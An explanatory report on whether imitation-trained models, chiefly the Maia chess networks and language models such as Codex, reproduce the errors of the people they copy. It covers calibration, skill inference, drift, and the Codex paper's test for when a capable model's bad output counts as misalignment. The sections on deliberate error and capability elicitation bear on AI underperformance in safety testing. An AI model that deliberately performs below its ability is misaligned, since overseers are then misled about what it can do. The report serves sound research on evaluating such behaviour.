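# Whether imitation-trained models deliberately reproduce the errors of the experts they copy

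## What does a model trained by imitation learn, and what would a deliberate error be?

Imitation training builds an AI model by having it predict what people did in records of their behaviour, such as chess games or written text. At each point in a record, the model assigns a probability to every possible next step, which is a move in chess or a token (a word or piece of a word) in text. The training procedure then adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the step the person took, whether or not that step was good. Some other methods train on success instead. For example, DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero learned from the results of games it played against itself.

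Large language models are first trained to imitate a very large body of text. A base model has had only this training. The chatbots and coding agents in public use are post-trained models, which have also been trained to follow instructions and succeed at tasks. Maia-2, a chess model, is a clear case of pure imitation. It takes a position and a player's rating and predicts the move such a player would make. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes its objective as matching human play at a given level, including the mistakes.

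People make many mistakes, so a model that predicts them well has to predict their mistakes too. When someone uses the model to play a game or write a program, a predicted mistake becomes the model's own move or line of code. The output looks the same whether or not the model could have produced something better. The difference matters wherever people infer what a model can do from what it does, as they do in much of AI safety testing.

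### The prediction objective

The usual measure of success in prediction training is the cross-entropy loss. For each step in the data, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened, and training lowers the average:

L(p̂) = E[−log p̂(x)], with x drawn from the human data.

The loss on a step is zero if the model gave that step a probability of 1, and large if the probability was close to 0. Suppose that 70% of players facing some position find the sound move and 30% play a particular losing one. A model that gives the sound move a probability q has an average loss of −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q). This is lowest at q = 0.7, where it is about 0.61 (using natural logarithms). A model with 99% on the sound move would make a better chess adviser, but its average loss is about 1.39, because its loss is 4.6 whenever the player errs. The objective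 therefore penalises a model for overestimating how well people play.

Real training never reaches the exact minimum. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that it should still get the overall frequencies about right. Suppose we take all the outputs to which the model gives more than some threshold probability, multiply their probabilities by a common factor s, and rescale all the probabilities to sum to one. At s = 1, the loss changes with s at a rate equal in size to the gap between the total probability the model puts on those outputs and their actual share of the data. If the gap is not zero, a slight rescaling would lower the loss, so an easy improvement remains. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) uses the same reasoning. If a model is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on 60% of them,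 lowering its confidence on those questions would reduce the loss.

This agreement between probabilities and frequencies is called calibration. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. Nakkiran and colleagues tested models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions and found that base models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Post-trained models were not reliably calibrated, nor were base models that reasoned step by step before answering.

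Calibration is a weaker property than knowledge. A model that predicted the overall blunder rate for every position could be calibrated, but it would be useless for telling which positions cause blunders. The frequencies an imitation-trained model learns are those of what people do or write next. On a quiz, these mostly agree with the truth, since people who write down the capital of France mostly get it right. On a subject where most writers are wrong, a perfectly trained base model would give most of its probability to the wrong answer.

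### Sampling, ratings and blunders

The rule for choosing a move from the model's probabilities is set after training, and it greatly affects how often errors appear. Sampling picks a move at random according to its probability, so in the position above the model would play the losing move 30% of the time, like the players in its data. A setting called temperature (T) adjusts the probabilities by raising each to the power 1/T and rescaling. At a temperature of 0.5, the losing move's probability drops from 30% to about 16%. Top-choice play always takes the most likely move, so it would never play the losing move here, but it would play it every time if 60% of players did.

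The best temperature depends on the purpose. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested Codex, OpenAI's early code-writing model, on short programming problems. With one attempt per problem, a mid-sized version did best at a temperature of 0.2. When it had a hundred attempts and only one had to work, it did best at 0.8, because the attempts varied more.

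Chess suits the study of imitated error because players have numerical ratings and computers can judge their moves. An Elo rating measures playing strength and is computed from results against rated opponents. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% of the available points. The free website Lichess, whose public database of games has supplied data for several imitation-trained models, uses a related system called Glicko-2. Researchers judge individual moves with an engine, a chess program such as Stockfish that plays far better than any human. A blunder is a move that, by the engine's estimate, sharply lowers the player's chance of winning. Each study sets its own threshold, and Jiao and colleagues count a move as a blunder if it lowers that chance by more than 10 percentage points compared with the best move.

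### Inferring the player's skill

Most training data carry no label for how competent the person was. A model can still predict better by working it out from what came before. If x is the context so far, y the next step, and s the skill of the person, then

p(y|x) = Σₛ p(s|x) p(y|x, s).

The first factor is the probability, given the context, that the person has skill s, and the second is the probability that a person of that skill would do y next. The model's prediction is an average over the kinds of people who might have produced the context, weighted by how likely each kind is. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) describe the general case in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They argue that when a hidden property connects the parts of a document, a model has to infer that property to predict the text. Skill is one such property, as are a writer's opinions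 and style.

A model might be trained on equal numbers of games by novices, who blunder on 20% of their moves, and experts, who blunder on 2%. Before a new player moves, the model gives each kind of player a probability of one half, so the predicted chance of a blunder is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 11%. If the first move is a blunder, the probability that the player is a novice rises to 10/11, or 91%, because novices blunder ten times as often as experts. The chance of a blunder on the next move then rises to about 18%. If the player instead makes ten moves without a blunder, which a novice does with probability 0.8¹⁰, about 0.11, and an expert with probability 0.98¹⁰, about 0.82, the probability of a novice falls to 12% and the chance of a blunder to about 4%. A single blunder after those ten moves would raise the chance of another to about 12%.

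| What the model has seen | Probability of a novice | Chance that the next move is a blunder |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 11% |
| One blunder | 91% | 18% |
| Ten clean moves | 12% | 4% |
| Ten clean moves, then a blunder | 57% | 12% |

The same arithmetic applies when the model samples its own moves and reads them back as context. If it happens to sample a blunder at the start, the chance of a second blunder rises from 11% to 18%. The average over many games still stays at 11%, because about half the games turn into novices' games and half into experts' games, as if the model had picked a player at random and kept to that player throughout. The errors of an ideal imitator of this kind are clustered, but they don't become more frequent on average as the game goes on.

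Trained models do appear to make such inferences. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained a small language model only to predict the next character in the text of 16 million Lichess games. He then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activations, to tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time, against 69.3% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. When Karvonen began games with 20 random moves, the probe classed 99.4% of them as low-skill play, and the model's win rate against Stockfish's weakest level was 16.7%, compared with 69.6% from the normal starting position. Some of the drop could be because random openings produce positions unlike those in the training games. But unfamiliarity cannot easily explain all of it,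 because the win rate rose to 43.2% when Karvonen added a vector representing high skill to the model's activations.

After post-training, a language model is no longer a pure imitator, so evidence about base models applies to it only in part. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) treats a base model as a mixture of personas, any of which the context can call up, and describes post-training as replacing that flexibility with one consistent assistant's voice. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) holds that post-training assembles this assistant from fragments of many speakers, so it still has human sources.

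### Three causes of a bad output

A bad output from an imitation-trained model can be a reproduced error, an incapacity error, or the result of bad luck or drift in sampling. In a reproduced error, the model could have done better but errs because it predicts that the person it imitates would err. In an incapacity error, the model cannot work out the better answer. Bad luck is when sampling picks a low-probability option, and drift is when one bad sample, once in the context, makes further ones more likely.

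Kalai and colleagues show that incapacity errors would occur even if the training data contained no mistakes. Some facts follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only if it has enough examples. Birthdays are the standard example. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, we should expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Other errors come from the design of the model. Language models of the 1980s chose each word based on the previous two. After "completely out of", such a model cannot tell whether the sentence began with "she" and should end "her mind" or began with "he" and should end "his mind". It must fail on at least half of such cases, however good its data.

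A model's capacity can depend on how long it gets to work. Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D occurs in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and reached the right answer, 1. V3 lacked the means to count the Ds in a single step, partly because it receives text in chunks such as "EEP" rather than as separate letters. Its wrong answers were almost certainly not copied from people, since people can count the Ds in a short word.

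Kalai and colleagues list "garbage in, garbage out", the copying of falsehoods from training text, as a further source of error. This category is close to reproduced error but broader. If every source a model learned from gave the same false date, the model repeats it because it never learned the true one, and the error is one of incapacity. If the data also contained the true date, and the model gives that date in other contexts, the false one may be a reproduced error.

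Drift is the hardest of these to distinguish from imitation. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a dictionary that paired words with numbers, named one word per turn, and asked for a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, so they had the ability the task required. But by the fifteenth turn, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. To find out why, the researchers edited the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Length alone caused part of the decline, since accuracy at that turn was below its starting level even when all the earlier answers were correct.

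Larger models still showed the effect, but models that reasoned at length before answering did not. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the effect comes from training models to predict the most likely continuation, since a run of wrong sums is most likely to be followed by another wrong sum. If so, drift and imitation share a mechanism, because a chance error in the context can become evidence that the person being imitated is careless.

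Experiments can separate the causes to some extent, though a single bad output is not enough to identify its cause. If an experimenter draws many outputs for the same input and most are good, the bad one was an unlucky sample. An error caused by drift goes away when the experimenter replaces the model's earlier mistakes with correct steps. A reproduced error should disappear when the context points to a more skilled person. An error the model makes because it lacks the ability should persist through all of these changes.

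### The Codex paper's test for misalignment

In an appendix to their 2021 paper, Chen and colleagues turned the difference between "cannot" and "does not" into something testable. They argued that Codex, given its training, is better described as "trying" to continue the text in front of it than as "trying" to help the user. It should therefore complete confused code with more confused code, however well it could write. The condition they set for this kind of failure concerns a case where a model outputs B and the user would have preferred A. The model is misaligned with the user's intent if both of the following hold:

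1. It is capable of outputting A.
2. It is capable of telling the situations in which the user wants A from those in which the user wants B.

The first part excludes errors the model makes because it lacks the ability to avoid them. The second excludes misunderstandings, in which the model can write good code but lacks the information that good code was the aim.

Chen and colleagues use "capable" to include abilities that a model never shows in ordinary use. They give two sufficient conditions for a model to be capable of a task X. One is that somebody can get the model to do X by means that draw on what it already has: a different prompt, further training on far less data than the original training used, or direct changes to the network, which they call model surgery. The other is that the model can do some task Y that is impossible without doing X. Neither condition is necessary, so a failed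 attempt to bring out an ability does not prove that the model lacks it.

Neither condition specifies how reliably the model must perform. The full-sized Codex solved 28.8% of the test problems with one attempt at each, and 70.2% with a hundred. On one problem that Chen and colleagues print, a single attempt succeeds with a probability of 0.005. A correct program is therefore among the model's possible outputs, but if that were enough to call the model capable of solving the problem, nearly all its failures would look deliberate.

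Chen and colleagues applied the test by putting subtly buggy examples in the prompt, and Codex wrote buggier code than it did after clean examples. They considered another explanation, that buggy prompts might be so unlike the training data that the model becomes incapable of writing good code after them. They thought this unlikely to matter much, because public code contains plenty of similar bugs. In a footnote, they acknowledge that the definition has "various problems and subtleties" but don't name them.

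Some problems with the definition came up in the comments on a 2021 post on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI alignment. In the post, Beth Barnes, one of the paper's authors, repeated the definition and called for more work of this kind. A commenter pointed out that users want several things at once. If A means "working code" and B means "buggy code", the user prefers A only when all else is equal, and may also want the code to be short, clear and elegant. A model that falls short on one of these might be making a reasonable trade-off among them. To show that it is misaligned, one would have to show that it could have done better overall and that it understood how the user weighs these qualities. Reading A and B as two exact pieces of text avoids the problem, but then the model must be able to produce the exact text of A, which is seldom the ability of interest.

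Barnes agreed that the definition contains an unstated "all else being equal", but doubted that it would change many conclusions about the models of the time. Ideally, A would be the best answer by the user's standards and B would be any worse answer, though narrower categories are easier to analyse. Barnes's view seems right for bugs, since few users would prefer an elegant but wrong program to a correct one. It is less safe for a model trained by imitation, because a chess teacher who wants a realistic practice partner for a pupil wants the partner to blunder.

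The other objection is that the indirect route to "capable" requires knowing that task Y needs task X, which an observer who sees only inputs and outputs can never know. The model may reach Y through a larger result that implies X, without ever separating X out. The commenter thought that if the model could separate X out, a suitable prompt or further training should be able to elicit it, so the direct route would cover the case anyway. Barnes accepted that the indirect route needs assumptions about the model's internal workings, but defended it by comparing the case to subconscious knowledge in people. The part of a model that works out X might feed into its plans without being connected to its output, and then no prompt would make the model report X. The commenter agreed that this was possible, but replied that the indirect route gives good evidence of an ability without demonstrating it.

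If we test only behaviour, the objection looks decisive, and the direct route is the one to rely on. The direct route also has a weakness, because further training might teach the model something new, and Barnes acknowledged having no precise definition of how little training is little enough. The post gives a usable rule for prompts: the new wording should contain no information that would help a human do the task better.

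### A working sense of "deliberately"

Chen and colleagues put "intentionally" and "deliberately" in quotation marks because it is unclear to what extent a neural network of this type has intentions. The word is still useful if an experimenter can check whether it applies, so this report calls a model's error deliberate if it meets two conditions. First, the same model can reliably produce the better output on the same problem once somebody changes the prompt, the stated skill level or some small part of the network, without teaching it anything new about the problem. Second, the error depends on whom the model is imitating, so it becomes much less likely when that person's stated or implied skill rises and the problem stays the same.

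A deliberate error in this sense is the same as a reproduced error. The definition keeps the first half of the Codex test and replaces the second. It does not depend on what the user wants, because the chess teacher's practice partner blunders deliberately while doing exactly what the teacher asked. It also does not require awareness, a motive, or that the model compare two moves and pick the worse one.

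The definition also leaves open what happens inside the model while it errs. Jiao and colleagues distinguish two possibilities for a model that plays as a novice. It may have less knowledge of the position available than when it plays as an expert, or it may have the same knowledge and use it differently. Both fit the definition, because the better move returns when the rating goes up. Only in the second case does the network contain the information needed for the better move while it plays the worse one. Telling the two cases apart requires measuring the network's internal activity.

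## Do chess models trained on human games predict human mistakes?

An imitation-trained model can reproduce a human mistake only if it predicts that mistake. It is easy to make a chess program that loses to people, but its mistakes may not be ones people would make. Developers usually weaken an engine by limiting how far ahead it searches, as Lichess does with its computer opponents. The Maia project began in 2020 with the question of whether engines weakened this way play like weak human players.

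McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, tested 15 versions of Stockfish, with search limits from 1 to 15 half-moves (a half-move is one move by one player). They gave each version positions from human games and counted how often it picked the move the player had made. This move-matching accuracy ranged from 33% to 41%, and every version matched strong players better than weak ones. The versions that searched deepest were the best predictors at almost every human rating, even for beginners, who could not beat them.

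Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, can be weakened differently, by using a copy of its network from early in training. The best copy matched 46% of human moves, but accuracy barely changed with the player's rating. One copy matched 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. Both methods produce engines that lose about as often as weaker players but don't choose the same moves.

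### Nine networks for nine rating bands

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg built Maia with the same kind of network as the chess engine Leela, but trained it on human games instead of self-play. They trained nine networks, each on 12 million Lichess games between players in the same 100-point rating band, with the lowest band starting at 1100 and the highest at 1900. Each network predicted the next move from the current position and the previous 12 half-moves, without any search. Adding a small search reduced accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, and leaving out the earlier moves reduced it by about 3.

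Each band had its own test set of roughly 500,000 positions. The researchers excluded the first ten half-moves of every game, which players often know by heart, and all moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock. Each network was most accurate for players close to the band it was trained on and less accurate for stronger and weaker players. The 1100 network did best on players in the 1200s (50.8%), the 1500 network on players in the 1700s (52.2%), and the 1900 network on its own band (52.9%). On players rated 1100, the 1900 network scored only 46%. Neither Stockfish nor Leela had matched particular skill levels in this way.

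The differences between rating bands are still fairly small. The 1100 and 1900 networks chose the same move in 65% of positions, so much of what they learned applies to players across the whole range.

The nine-network design also makes it hard to say whether any of the errors are deliberate. If the 1100 network picks a losing move and the 1900 network avoids it, the 1100 network may be imitating weak players, or it may never have learned to find the better move. Distinguishing between these explanations requires a single network that can be set to play at either level.

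### One network for all ratings

Maia-2 (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) is such a network, trained on 169 million Lichess games at rapid time controls, which give each player roughly 8 to 15 minutes or more. It receives the current position and both players' rating bands, but no earlier moves, so an experimenter can change the stated ratings while holding the position fixed. Changing the rating of the player to move altered the predicted move in up to 22% of positions, compared with up to 6% for the opponent's rating.

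Tang and colleagues call a position "transitional" if the model predicts a worse move at lower ratings, then switches to the best move at some rating and keeps predicting it at every higher one. About 22% of positions were transitional for Maia-2, against about 17% for the nine original Maia networks. A stricter test is whether the probability of the best move rises at every step up the rating scale. For Maia-2, 27% of positions passed, compared with only 1% for the original networks, which often disagreed erratically. In one puzzle with a checkmate in one move, the original 1100 network predicted the mate but the 1700 network did not.

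Maia-2 responded to the same puzzle much more as you would expect people to. The probability it gave the mating move rose from 22% at a stated rating of 1100 to 45% at 1900, and the mate became its top choice from 1500, the puzzle's own difficulty rating, upwards. If it always plays its top choice, it therefore misses the mate at stated ratings below 1500, even though the same network finds it at higher ones.

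Transitional positions are therefore good candidates for deliberate error, but the 22% figure is not a rate of deliberate blunders. A "worse" move here is any move short of the best, and many such moves do little harm. A small shift in probability can also change the top choice. At a stated rating of 1900, a version of Maia-2 that sampled its moves would still miss the mate more than half the time. Finally, the measure compares the model's moves with an engine's, so it doesn't check whether real players improve at the same point.

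There is better evidence that the changes reduce serious mistakes overall. On randomly chosen positions from December 2023, the blunder rate among Maia-2's predicted moves fell smoothly as the stated rating rose.

### Earlier moves and the clock

The next model in the series, Maia-3, appeared in May 2026. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) compared it with its predecessors on 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games, which are faster than rapid ones. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) had assembled the positions to test their own model, Allie, in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*. Like the Maia test sets, this one leaves out the opening moves and moves made in the last 30 seconds.

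| Model | Earlier moves it receives | Move-matching accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-3 | Previous seven positions | 57.1% |
| Allie, with search | The whole game | 55.9% |
| Maia-2 | None | 52.0% |
| Original Maia, nearest-rated network | None, according to Monroe and colleagues | 51.6% |

The entry for the original Maia conflicts with the 2020 paper, which describes giving the networks the previous 12 half-moves. Either way, the two highest-scoring models receive earlier moves. Allie scored 55.7% without search, so its search matters little here.

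Monroe and colleagues measured the effect of history separately by training small versions of Maia-3 with and without it. Accuracy was 54.0% with the current position alone and 55.4% when seven earlier positions were added, and going back 31 positions brought no further gain. History therefore explains only part of the gap between Maia-2 and Maia-3. Maia-2 was also at a disadvantage on this test because it was trained on rapid games, and Lichess rates rapid and blitz on separate scales.

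*Otter* (Tarun Kumar S, August 2026) reports a larger effect. Otter is a small model for rapid games, tested on 1.1 million positions spread evenly over 11 rating bands. With only the position and the ratings, it matched 47.61% of moves. Adding the last 20 moves raised this by 5.24 points to 52.85%, and adding the time control and remaining clock time raised it another 2.38 points to 55.23%. Both additions helped in every rating band.

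The 5.24 points probably overstate what history would add to a stronger model. Otter's position-only version scored 5.6 points below the average Tang and colleagues reported for Maia-2, on a different test set, so some of the gain may just make up for a weak starting point. Otter's test also included openings, where earlier moves are especially informative. History and clock together added 12.6 points in the first five moves, compared with 6.5 in the middlegame.

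These figures cover all moves, good and bad, so they don't show that context helps predict errors specifically. Dziwniel and Lu (2026) tested the effect of the clock more directly in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*. They trained two nearly identical models on Lichess games, giving one the clock times and the pace of recent moves and the other blank values in their place. The timing information added only 0.73 points of accuracy overall, but 2.45 points when players had less than 5% of their starting time left.

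Dziwniel and Lu then sampled moves from both models in positions where the players had actually been that short of time. The players blundered in 11.6% of these positions, the model with the clock in 11.4%, and the model without it in 9.5%. When the researchers kept the same positions but changed the clock input to show plenty of time, the blunder rate of the model with the clock fell to 9.0%.

| Who chose the moves, on the same boards | Blunder rate |
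|---|---|
| Human players, short of time | 11.6% |
| Model given the real clock | 11.4% |
| Model given no clock | 9.5% |
| Model given a comfortable clock | 9.0% |

Without the clock as an input, a model can't distinguish the extra blunders from noise, but adding it makes their overall frequency predictable. The last row also shows that about a fifth of the model's blunders depended on the player's stated circumstances, since the board had not changed. These blunder rates come from a single training run of each model.

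Maia-3 learned from games with the time-pressured moves removed. A larger version of Dziwniel and Lu's model beat it by 0.4 points under Maia-3's test rules, and by 4.9 points in the positions with the least time left. So the 57.1% in the table is no longer the best result, and it comes from a test that excludes the moves on which people err most.

### What overall accuracy hides

Even without that exclusion, move-matching accuracy would be a poor measure of how well a model predicts mistakes. Suppose that 5% of moves are blunders. A model that matched 60% of the other moves and none of the blunders would score 57%, about the same as Maia-3. Many of the matched moves are also easy to predict. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that every model did better when one move was clearly superior to the rest, and such moves are often obvious, like recapturing a piece.

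A model can match most human moves in an endgame and still make an occasional mistake that no human opponent would. Several people who played Allie online complained that it blundered late in the game, even though its move-matching accuracy is highest there. They knew they were facing a program, which may have affected their views.

A direct test would measure accuracy on blunders alone. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg plotted Maia's accuracy against the quality of the human's move, and Tang and colleagues later did the same for Maia-2. Neither paper gives a figure for blunders as a group, but in both studies accuracy dropped as the moves got worse. The original Maia still predicted large errors better than Leela did, and Maia-2 was more accurate than the original Maia over most of the range of move quality. Tarun Kumar S reports that Otter "systematically underpredicted" blunders, and describes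 this as a limitation of all earlier models of human chess.

Part of this underprediction comes from measuring accuracy by the model's top choice. In the earlier position where players split 70/30 between a sound move and a losing one, a perfect predictor's top choice is the sound move, so it scores zero on every game in which the player blundered, even though it correctly gave the blunder a 30% probability. Top-choice accuracy on blunders can only detect shared errors, which most players in a group make, and misses scattered errors, which differ from player to player.

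Tarun Kumar S also blames training, arguing that rare events carry little weight in the loss. That explanation is less convincing, because the loss is lowest when the model's predicted probabilities match the true frequencies, even for rare events. In Dziwniel and Lu's experiment, sampling from a model with the relevant information produced almost as many blunders as people made.

A suitable measure of the model's probabilities avoids the problem with top choices. In *UniMaia*, Siu and Istead (2026) report "expected accuracy", the average probability a model gives to the move the human played. They found that extra training could improve expected accuracy while slightly lowering top-choice accuracy, so the two measure different things. But expected accuracy rewards overconfidence. In the 70/30 position, a model with the correct probabilities has an expected accuracy of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3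 = 58%. A model that puts 99% on the sound move gets 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 69.6%, even though it gives only a 1% probability to a mistake that 30% of players make.

Perplexity does not have this flaw. It is the exponential of the cross-entropy loss, and corresponds to the number of equally likely moves that would give the same uncertainty. Maia-2's perplexity was 4.07, compared with 4.67 for the best of the original networks, so the typical probability (the geometric mean) given to the human's move rose from about 21% to about 25%.

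Tang and colleagues also split the moves by quality and compared Maia-2's probabilities with those of the original 1900 network. Maia-2 tended to give the human's move a higher probability, and its advantage was clearer for blunders and smaller errors than for the best moves. This is some of the best evidence that Maia-2 improved at predicting mistakes specifically. The comparison favors Maia-2 a little, though, because the 1900 network had learned only from fairly strong players and could be expected to give too little probability to weaker players' blunders.

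### Predicting that a blunder is coming

Another approach is to predict only whether the player will blunder, not which move they will play. Some positions lead to more mistakes than others, so in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) built predictors from features of the position, such as the share of legal moves that are blunders. They also considered the opponent's possible replies to each blunder. If most of those replies are themselves blunders, only a few punish the original one, which could make the blunder harder to notice in advance.

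For the Maia project, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained separate networks to predict blunders, using 182 million blunders and 272 million other moves. They counted a move as a blunder if it lowered the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. Half of the test moves were blunders, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The best network was right 67.7% of the time from the board alone, and 71.7% when it also received the players' ratings, the share of time each had left, and the engine's evaluation of the position.

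Blunders are therefore partly predictable, but the network's warnings would be less reliable in an ordinary game. If 5% of moves are blunders, and the network correctly classifies 71.7% of both blunders and other moves, only about 12% of its warnings would be followed by a blunder.

The researchers also took positions that occurred more than ten times in their data and had models predict whether over 10% of the players who faced each one had blundered. Their best network was right 76.9% of the time, again on a balanced test. They suggest that this task is easier because grouping many decisions averages out the noise in each. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because positions that recur this often come mostly from the beginning or end of a game. Still, what an imitation-trained model learns is closer to how often many players make a mistake than to any one player's decision.

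It is less clear how well the move-predicting networks had learned these frequencies. In a supplement, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg say that the specialised networks predicted blunders far better than the move-predicting ones, but they give no figures and don't explain how they turned move predictions into blunder predictions. If they used only a network's top choice, they would have missed every blunder to which it gave a substantial but lower probability.

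### Are the blunder probabilities right?

A model's predicted chance of a blunder in position x, for a player with rating r, is the sum of its probabilities for all the moves that an engine counts as blunders:

P(blunder | x, r) = Σ p̂(m | x, r), summed over the blunders m available in x.

If a position has two losing moves, and the model gives them probabilities of 18% and 12%, the predicted chance of a blunder is 30%. To test calibration, one would collect thousands of positions with a predicted chance near 30% and count how often the players blundered. Repeating the test at 5%, 10% and so on would show whether the model can tell dangerous positions from safe ones and whether its predicted chances are accurate. The test needs only game records, an engine and the model's probabilities, but none of the papers on Maia, Maia-2, Maia-3 or Otter reports it.

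Dziwniel and Lu come closest, but they grouped positions by the time left on the clock instead of by the predicted chance of a blunder. They measured how much worse each move was than the engine's best move, in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). Human moves lost an average of 60 centipawns when time was ample and 136 when it was nearly gone. Moves sampled from the model given the clock time had average losses within a few centipawns of the human average in all four groups. The model without the clock time lost more than humans did when time was ample, and 14.9 centipawns less than they did when time was shortest.

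The clockless model's errors go in opposite directions, so averaging over all positions would partly hide them. Averages within each clock group could hide errors too. A model could produce the right 11% of blunders in time trouble by giving every position an 11% chance of a blunder, or by blundering in different positions from people. An imitation-trained model can match the overall rate of human blunders and how that rate changes with time pressure, but how well its probabilities match human behaviour in individual positions remains largely unmeasured.

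### The ceiling on prediction

No model could reach 100% accuracy, because people play different moves in the same position, and even one person may not repeat a choice. The best possible top-choice score in any position is the share of players who choose the most popular move, which is 70% in the 70/30 position. The ceiling for a whole test set is the average of these shares. Nobody can compute that average directly, because most positions occur only once.

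Monroe and colleagues think that Maia-3 is close to the ceiling for weak and average players, where accuracy levels off at around 50%. They argue that weak players are easy to understand but inconsistent, which creates uncertainty that no model can remove. Strong players are consistent but hard to understand, so a better model could still reduce the uncertainty about their moves. Larger models support this explanation, since they brought much bigger gains for strong players than for weak ones. In *Predicting Human Chess Moves*, Zhong, Huang and Greenberg (2025) found a different pattern with much simpler models, which predict a move from the few moves before it. These models' accuracy fell most for both novices and experts.

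A plateau is only weak evidence of a ceiling, because the ceiling depends on the information the model receives. In Monroe and colleagues' experiment, earlier positions helped most with low-rated players, whose moves had seemed the most random. Otter's accuracy on players rated below 1100 rose from 42.3% to 49.5% with history and clock time. Information about a player's habits, tiredness or opening preparation might raise it further. Any unpredictability left after that would be inherent randomness, but nobody knows how much there is.

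At the top of the rating scale, some of the model's remaining errors are clearly its own. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) combines Maia-3 with Stockfish's evaluations of its candidate moves. On blitz games by players rated above 3000, this raised the accuracy of the top predicted move from 60.1% to 66.1%. The evaluations helped most where Maia-3's top choice had a tactical flaw and the human had avoided it. In those positions, Maia-3 predicted mistakes that the players did not make, which points to incapacity errors, because the model missed flaws that the players saw.

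## Why do such models play better or worse than the people they copy?

Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues report in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that each of the nine original Maia networks plays above the level of the people it learned from. They compare playing the 1100 network to playing a committee of 1100-rated players. The members' idiosyncratic mistakes tend to average out, although the network still makes many human-like blunders. Whether a mistake averages out depends on how many players make it.

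### Scattered and shared errors

Suppose six players in ten find the winning move in one position, and seven in ten make the same blunder in another. A model that has learned these frequencies and samples its moves at a temperature of 1 errs as often as the players do in both positions. If it always plays its most likely move instead, it does better than the average player in the first position, because it finds the winning move every time, and worse in the second, because it blunders every time.

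| Position | Players who err | Sampling at temperature 1 | Sampling at temperature 0.5 | Top-choice play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six in ten find the win | 40% | 40% | 31% | 0% |
| Seven in ten make the same blunder | 70% | 70% | 84% | 100% |

The right move can be the model's top choice even if most players miss it. If three players in ten find it and the other seven choose seven different losing moves, the right move gets 30% and each losing move gets 10%. Averaging can therefore remove errors that are scattered across different moves, but it preserves an error that most players share, even if a large minority find the right move.

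Whether the committee is stronger than its members over a whole game depends on the balance between the two kinds. A player who faces nine positions like the first and one like the second makes 4.3 errors on average, while top-choice play makes the same single error in every game.

Some serious blunders are of the second kind. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues report that when a player makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen to be captured, Maia predicts the exact mistake more than 25% of the time. If the predicted move is the one Maia ranks highest, then Maia would make the same blunder in those positions when set to always play its highest-ranked move.

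A shared error is also easy to mistake for an incapacity error, because repeated draws mostly produce the same blunder.

More sharpening does not help with shared errors. *SIMIT* (2026) analyses training that rewards a model for agreeing with its own most common answer to a question. If that answer starts with a probability of at least 75% and the model draws 32 answers per round, the answer has at least a 98% chance of staying the most common throughout ten rounds, whether it is right or wrong. This result holds when the model adapts to each question separately. Training on many questions together can correct some wrong majority answers, because what the model learns from one question may carry over to another.

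### When an imitator can beat its best source

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, turned the committee idea into theorems. They say that a model "transcends" its sources if it earns a higher average reward than the best of them, so beating the average source is not enough. If R is the average reward on the test questions, f̂ the trained model and f₁ to fₖ the k experts who produced the data, the condition is

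R(f̂) > max R(fᵢ), taken over all the experts i.

In their setting, an expert drawn at random answers each question, and the model has unlimited data and can fit any function. Cross-entropy training then makes the model's probabilities equal to the average of the experts' probabilities. The expected reward from sampling is a weighted sum of those probabilities, so it is also an average:

R(f̂) = (1/k) Σᵢ R(fᵢ) ≤ max R(fᵢ).

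A model that samples at a temperature of 1 cannot outperform the best expert, because an average cannot exceed the largest value in it. The model matches the best expert only if all the experts are equally good.

Top-choice play is not subject to this limit because its reward is not a weighted sum of the experts' rewards. The move with the highest average probability can be the right one even if each expert usually plays something else. The researchers prove that top-choice play beats the best expert if and only if sampling does so at every temperature below some threshold. The proof relies only on the fact that sampling approaches top-choice play as the temperature approaches zero.

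The theorem doesn't say when top-choice play will beat the best expert, so the paper works out two cases. One has a single noisy expert, who plays a random legal move with probability ρ and otherwise plays the best move. Even with ρ = 0.9 and 20 legal moves, the expert plays the best move 14.5% of the time (10% from non-random play and 4.5% by chance) and each other move only 4.5% of the time, so top-choice play would always pick the best move.

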